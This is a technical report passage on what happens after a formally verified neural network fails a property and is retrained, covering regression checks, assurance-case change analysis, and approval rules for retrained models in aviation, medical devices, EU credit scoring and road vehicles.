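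Retraining raises accuracy from 96.8% to 97.5%, but the new network mishandles 80 encounters that the old one handled correctly. Someone has to examine these cases individually, because a single turn towards an intruder can matter more than dozens of needless turns away. If the correct advice is unknown, the engineer can still list every encounter where the advice changed and ask an expert to judge the changes.

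If a regression affects one encounter in 10,000, a random sample needs about 30,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Extra samples near the counterexamples used for training are worthwhile, because the network's behaviour has probably changed most there. But retraining can also do harm elsewhere, as the TaxiNet experiments showed, so those samples are not enough on their own.

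When a network has few inputs, the comparison can be much more thorough. An engineer could run the old and new versions of HorizontalCAS at all of its roughly 2.15 million grid points and list every changed advisory, but this would leave the inputs between the points unchecked. Christensen and colleagues note that an earlier version of the safety net covered those inputs by dividing the input space into boxes and using verifiers on each. An engineer could do the same for a pair of networks by writing a new property requiring both to give the same advice everywhere outside the region under repair.

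To trace a regression to its cause, the engineer needs to know exactly how the retraining was done. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, list the origin of the data, the training settings, the software components, the validation results and the decisions the system makes in use. For a counterexample-guided loop, it makes sense to add:

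- the weights before and after retraining
- every counterexample, its corrected label and the reason for the correction
- the exact formula of each property
- the verifier's version, settings and results
- the random seeds
- the number of rejected networks, which shows how far selection may have weakened the test results.

Repeating a training run with the same settings may give slightly different weights, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A developer therefore has to keep the verified weights as well as the instructions for producing them.

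### Change-impact analysis

An engineer can review six items of evidence by hand, but the assurance case for a self-driving car may contain more than 150 smaller cases, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). Change-impact analysis finds the parts of the case that a change affects by following links from the changed component to the evidence that depends on it, and from that evidence to the claims it supports.

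*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) describes how developers traditionally traced the effects of a change on safety evidence by hand, and proposes a way to highlight some of those effects automatically. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022), Cheng, Doan and colleagues turn each piece of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula, so that software can search the assurance case for evidence that no longer holds. Their example is a factory vehicle with camera-based emergency braking.

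Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register in which every item of evidence lists the components it depends on and how critical each one is. The default effects of a change are:

| Dependency | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

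"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds, a default that is too lenient for formal proofs. In the tiny network used earlier to explain re-verification, changing one weight by less than 1% broke the property, and no reviewer could have seen this from the size of the change. For formal proofs, an organisation would have to count every change of weights as major, which Srivastava's scheme allows.

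Srivastava acknowledges two other weaknesses in the register. It can trace only the dependencies that someone has declared. If the entry for a monitor mentions the sensors but not the network, retraining the network will appear not to affect the monitor. The register also doesn't add up small changes, so a long series of minor updates could take a model far from the version the developer tested.

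The reason a claim holds also matters. In Li and Chen's example, a rule states that two quantities, x and y, are equal. One developer has measured x as 0 and another has measured y as 0, so both conclude that x and y are 0. If the source of the x measurement proves unreliable, the first developer can no longer support the conclusion, but the second still can. Because their conclusions were identical, a record of where the evidence came from is needed to tell which developer has to measure again.

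### Continuous assurance

Continuous assurance means keeping the assurance case up to date throughout a system's life. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) requires a reassessment at regular intervals and after every major change. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, treats data from the field as the main source for improving the case. It also requires the case to stay valid the whole time the vehicle is in service. For a retrained model, this means renewing the case before the new weights go into use.

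Researchers have applied at least two of the recent proposals to real systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* includes a case study of AV2.0, Wayve's driving system. Lee and colleagues applied their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. They also provide a template for model updates that involves comparing each version with the previous one and repeating the regression tests. They point out that if a system is built on another company's language model, the supplier may change the model without notice, so the system's owner may not know that the evidence needs checking.

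Other proposals have had more limited trials. Murphy and colleagues demonstrated their analysis on a family of medical devices, but not on a retrained model. Li and Chen tested their proposal on recorded data from six fields. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses three scenarios to show how evidence from operation can raise or lower confidence in a claim. If a developer used such a method for a retrained network, confidence gained from operating the old network should not automatically carry over.

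In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues plan to sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after each change. Developers would then renew the evidence in order of cost and importance. So far, they have built only the part for the design stage, which they illustrate with a hypothetical robot that inspects a nuclear store. Srivastava also uses an invented example, a customer-service agent, and Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda.

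None of this work appears to follow a neural network from a failed proof through retraining to a renewed assurance case. Nirujan and colleagues found a similar gap when they reviewed 44 studies of responsible AI in production. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them under realistic conditions.

### Can automatic renewal hide a changed assumption?

Abeywickrama and colleagues' software automatically rewrites parts of the assurance case when a formal specification or its verification result changes. This keeps the document consistent, but it could hide the weakening of a claim. Suppose a retrained network fails Property 2 at distances just above the property's minimum of 55,947.691. An engineer raises the minimum to 58,000, and the proof succeeds. The updated case again shows that the network has Property 2. A reader who doesn't compare the formulas will not notice that the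 property now covers fewer encounters.

Abeywickrama and colleagues would automate the work only for claims with little impact and leave high-stakes ones to people. Srivastava's register can flag an approval for review but leaves the decision to the person responsible. Both safeguards depend on someone noticing what has changed. It would help if the software listed every altered formula, input range and threshold for the reviewer, who could easily miss a single changed number in a complete new assurance case.

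Such a list omits any assumption that nobody wrote down. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose monitors that compare the system's operating conditions with the assumptions made during design, but these monitors can also check only written assumptions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends introducing changes to machine-learning components in stages, because their full effect can be hard to predict. A limited release can reveal a mistaken assumption before it affects the whole fleet, if the problem is common enough to appear during the trial.

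Renewing the case by hand has the same problem. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found manual maintenance costly and prone to error, and a tired reviewer can overlook a changed distance limit as easily as software can. Automation is most useful for rerunning checks and finding differences, while a person who understands the system decides whether each changed assumption is acceptable.

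## Rules for retraining approved models

Authorities approve a particular version of a system, and retraining produces a different one. Whether the developer then needs new approval depends on the field, and the rules differ in content and legal force. None of the rules described below lets a developer release a retrained network merely because a verifier has proved its properties.

Suppose a verifier finds a counterexample in a network that is already in use. The developer adds corrected examples, retrains the network in the laboratory and proves the property for the new weights. The architecture and the purpose stay the same. For four invented products, the position is as follows:

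| Product | Property that the old network broke | What the developer must do before release |
|---|---|---|
| Software that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots | A heavier aircraft never gets a higher recommendation | Obtain approval of the design change, with renewed evidence |
| US medical software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans | A tiny change in brightness never removes a flag | Follow a change plan authorised earlier or, without one, make a new submission if the change is significant |
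| Credit-scoring system in the European Union | Applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision | From 2 December 2027, repeat the conformity assessment if the retraining is a "substantial modification" |
| Camera network for emergency braking | Slight changes to the pixels never hide a pedestrian | Assess the effect on the vehicle's type approval and obtain an extension if needed |

### Aviation

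Europe has general rules for certifying aircraft, but detailed requirements for machine learning are still only proposals. In the meantime, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes concept papers, which are only guidance, and applies them to certification projects through special conditions. A special condition is an additional requirement for a product with novel features, and it binds the applicant once EASA makes it part of the project.

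EASA's current concept paper, Issue 02, dates from March 2024 and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them under human oversight. EASA has since released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* builds on EASA's first concept paper.

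Permanent European rules will take longer. EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would follow. EASA is basing the rules on Issue 02 of its concept paper, so that paper is the best available guide to what they will require.

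**Learning in service** is excluded for now. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the European and American approaches from the point of view of three aerospace companies. They explain that EASA will initially accept only offline supervised learning, in which developers train the network on labelled examples before it goes into use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" from "learning" AI in its 2024 roadmap, and its first approvals will focus on networks that stay fixed after deployment. A network that updates itself in use, like Wei and Liu's movement predictor, therefore has no route to approval yet. Counterexample-guided retraining fits these limits if the developer does it offline and treats the result as a new version.

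Both authorities are also starting with less critical functions. Aviation standards rank components by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. EASA will not initially accept networks at levels A or B. A collision-avoidance network such as those in ACAS Xu could well fall into one of these levels, in which case EASA would not yet accept even the original network, whatever a verifier had proved about it.

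The altitude adviser resembles a real product, Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which uses a compact neural network to suggest an altitude and leaves the decision to the pilot. The function is classified as level D. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. The two then agreed on how Collins would show compliance and recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", which the FAA uses for novel features. Bezzecchi and his co-authors stress that the requirements were not relaxed for the network even though it was only a small part of a larger system.

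### A retrained network as a design change

The general European certification rules classify changes to an approved design as minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the characteristics that matter for airworthiness, so the classification of a retrained model depends on that effect rather than on how much its weights changed. Design organisations with the right approval can usually approve minor changes themselves, while major ones normally go to EASA. If retraining corrects a few altitude recommendations and the pilot can ignore them all, the developer has a reasonable argument that the change is minor. The argument is weaker if the recommendations also change on ordinary flights.

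EASA's guidance requires an impact analysis for any change to the onboard computing platform or the development environment, to determine which assurance objectives the applicant has to reassess. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that prior certification does not carry over automatically. This provision concerns the platform, but new weights change the approved network itself, so they presumably need at least as much analysis. The table applies EASA's main objectives to the altitude adviser, and its right-hand column is an inference from those objectives.

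| Objective | What the applicant must show | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | The data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled | Check the added examples and their labels |
| LM-02, LM-05 | The network meets its performance targets on independent data | Test the new weights on data that played no part in the repair |
| LM-03 | The applicant has identified the training tools, and qualified them if relying on them | Reassess if the repair used new tools |
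| LM-04 | Performance on new inputs stays within a calculated limit | Recalculate the limit |
| LM-06 | Conversion to the onboard software does not degrade the network | Repeat the comparison with the new weights |

The applicant must also document the whole process well enough to trace how each version of the network came about. A counterexample-guided loop can produce dozens of versions in an afternoon, but only the released one needs the full set of evidence.

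**Formal methods** so far play a small part in this scheme. EASA is exploring them as an acceptable means of compliance. In the ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied them to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings so that ground staff can plan maintenance. They concluded that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several key objectives in Issue 02. They supplemented these methods with statistical techniques, some to check data quality.

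For the altitude adviser, a proof over the full range of inputs would show that it never recommends a higher altitude for a heavier aircraft. But a network that always recommended 20,000 feet would also satisfy this property, so the developer still needs test data.

The FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. A proof bears most directly on two of them, behaviour and sensitivity. Behaviour includes what the network does outside its intended operating conditions, and sensitivity is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. A verifier might prove, for example, that a 1% error in the aircraft's measured weight never moves the recommendation by more than 500 feet. The other four are precision on the modelling data, expected error in use, statistical confidence in the output and completeness of the data. These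 depend on data that a proof about the network does not cover.

### The joint aviation standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are writing a common standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

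Both authorities will probably accept the published standard as a means of showing compliance, as they do DO-178C, the established standard for aircraft software, but it will not be law. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

The draft treats the network and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit. Developers take this unit through its own cycle of data management, design, training and verification before they integrate it into conventional software and hardware. They must then show that the trained network still performs as well on the actual system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, they can show this only after integration, not by checking the software and hardware items separately. Developers would presumably have to repeat at least the verification and this final check for a retrained network.

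EASA fears that the draft may arrive too late for the European rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process, when the evidence should concern the network installed on the aircraft. A formal proof is the kind of evidence the FAA prefers, but the FAA might not accept one in place of tests.

### Medical devices and change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some retraining in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Manufacturers can use this procedure with all three main routes to the US market: premarket approval for the riskiest devices, 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing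 ones, and De Novo classification for new types of lower-risk devices.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, first finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. It is not binding, since the FDA states that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities" (quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens). The exemption from new submissions, however, is based on a statute, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022.

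A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises as the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. For the stroke software, an invented plan might read:

- **Modifications.** The manufacturer may retrain the existing architecture when a verifier finds a scan whose flag disappears after a brightness change of up to 1%.
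- **Methods.** Radiologists label every added scan. The new version must find at least 92% of the strokes in a test set from hospitals that supplied no training data. A verifier must prove the brightness property around 500 reference scans.
- **Impact.** Retraining could make the software miss more small strokes or do worse on one manufacturer's scanners, so the test results must cover each of these groups separately.

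After the counterexample, the manufacturer might end up with any of these versions:

| Retrained version | Release under the plan? |
|---|---|
| All 500 proofs succeed, and it finds 94% of strokes | Yes, if the results for each group are also acceptable |
| All 500 proofs succeed, and it finds 91% of strokes | No, because it fails the accuracy test |
| It passes every test but has a new architecture | No, because the plan covers only the existing one |
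| It passes every test but also flags brain tumours | No, because its purpose has changed |

The second version shows that a proof may achieve little by itself, and the first shows that a plan has to be precise about statistics. If the test set contains 400 strokes, a result of 94% has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the true figure could be as low as 91.7%. The plan should therefore specify whether the 92% minimum applies to the measured figure or to the lower end of the range.

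A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which generally require a new submission for a significant modification. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs one. Labelling and quality-system obligations still apply to changes inside the plan.

A plan helps only if the FDA authorised it before the manufacturer needed it. A manufacturer that first considers formal verification after a failure cannot write a plan and immediately release the retrained network under it. The manufacturer is therefore better off defining the properties, the verifier's settings and the permitted loss of accuracy before the first submission.

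### "Substantial modification" under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is directly binding throughout the European Union. It requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. Credit scoring for individuals is one high-risk use, and the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body.

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements in July 2026. *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products that have their own EU legislation.

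Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user and isn't meant to be distributed further. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

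Retraining is therefore not automatically a substantial modification, though some commentators take a stricter view. Compliance Kit's *Substantial Modification (EU AI Act)*, a page from a compliance vendor, lists "re-training a high-risk AI system with new data" as an example, along with a large improvement in accuracy beyond the declared values. The definition contains no such rule, so this is the vendor's inference.

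The Act's preamble gives the stricter view some support, however. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a new assessment is appropriate whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and almost any retraining may do so. The definition requires an actual effect on compliance, and the articles take precedence over the preamble if the two conflict, but a cautious provider will still take the recital's broader wording into account.

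Suppose the credit-scoring provider repairs the unfair decisions with a method like ProF, which lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average in its tests. If the provider had declared an accuracy of 85%, an average drop would leave the new version at about 82.7%, and the provider would have to correct the declaration. Whether the retraining is also a substantial modification depends on whether 82.7% is still adequate for the purpose. It also depends on whether the word "affects" covers improvements, since removing unlawful discrimination changes compliance for the better. If it does, repairing the system under the Act is more burdensome than leaving it alone, even though Article 20 obliges a provider to take corrective action immediately when it has reason to think that a system does not comply.

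A provider can avoid most of this uncertainty by planning the retraining in advance. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider fixed at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. It refers to systems that "continue to learn" after release, which fits a self-updating network better than one that developers retrain in the laboratory. But Article 3(23) excludes planned changes without mentioning continued learning, so planned offline retraining should also qualify. For example, the documentation could fix the inputs, the architecture, the fairness property and the minimum accuracy. It could also fix a proved region of weights, although neither article mentions this technique.

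Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble treats such a change as essentially the same as a substantial modification. A provider that finds a counterexample in November 2027 could retrain and release the system before the requirements apply, but the same repair two months later could bring the whole system under the Act's requirements for risk management, data and documentation for the first time.

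The AI Act applies directly to medical devices, so the stroke software would have to meet both the Act and the device rules if its manufacturer sold it in Europe. For aircraft and motor vehicles, the Act relies mainly on each sector's legislation, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications.

### Road vehicles

In most countries outside North America, a new type of vehicle needs type approval, an authority's confirmation that it meets the technical requirements. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates to approved vehicles. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and is binding in countries that apply it. It was not written specifically for AI, but its definition of a software update includes a change of configuration parameters, according to Glama's *UN R156*, an unofficial copy. New weights for a braking network would seem to meet this definition, whether they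 count as software or as parameters.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to operate a software update management system. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems*, written by a testing company, describes what such a system has to do. For the braking network, the manufacturer would:

1. identify every vehicle that carries the old weights
2. check that the new weights are compatible with each vehicle's other software and hardware
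3. determine whether the update affects anything covered by the type approval.

itemis' *UNECE R156* adds that step 3 applies to every update, including those that a workshop installs by cable. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer may need an extension of it. The manufacturer also has to keep track of which software versions belong to which approval. It does this with an identification number for each UN regulation concerned, such as Regulation 152 on emergency braking for cars.

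In the example, the third step determines how long the release takes. Approval tests for emergency braking check whether a car slows down in time for an obstacle on a test track. A proof that slight pixel changes to certain images never hide a pedestrian does not show that the car still brakes as early. The retrained network might recognise the same pedestrians half a second later. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car would travel another seven metres in that time. The manufacturer would therefore probably have to repeat at least some of the braking tests to show that the approval is unaffected.

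GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records a new series of amendments to the regulation that may require manufacturers to change their update management systems. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in May 2026 a working group was still discussing how the identification numbers should apply to separate components and how to number type approvals after updates.

ISO/PAS 8800, published by the International Organization for Standardization in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. A manufacturer can use it to organise the assurance case for the braking network, including the evidence for a retrained version, but following it does not replace type approval or the assessment of an update.

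### Where a proof could save time

Most of these rules depend on what a change affects, so a developer could shorten the process by comparing the old and new networks with a verifier, as in the earlier HorizontalCAS example.

Suppose that the altitude adviser broke its property only for aircraft heavier than 70 tonnes. The developer can write a new property, which requires the two networks' recommendations to differ by no more than 200 feet for every lighter aircraft. Its satisfaction function is

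f = 200 − |new recommendation − old recommendation|.

The verifier treats the two networks as one larger network with shared inputs. If it proves the property, the developer has strong evidence that retraining changed little for lighter aircraft, and can concentrate new tests on the heavier ones. The proof would also help the developer argue that the design change is minor, although the authority may disagree. The developer also has to consider what the pilot sees. If the display rounds to the nearest 1,000 feet, a shift from 35,450 to 35,550 feet changes the displayed recommendation from 35,000 to 36,000.

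Such a proof is realistic for a network with a few inputs and possibly for some credit-scoring networks. For brain scans and road cameras, current verifiers could compare the two networks only around selected images, so the manufacturers would still need tests to find out what else the retraining had changed.

The faulty version may remain in use during this process, but the failed proof can help the operator restrict it before retraining starts. If the verifier can prove that the old altitude adviser has the property for all aircraft up to 70 tonnes, the operator could switch off its recommendations for heavier aircraft. The authority may have to accept this restriction first, because it also changes an approved system, but it is much easier to assess than new model weights.
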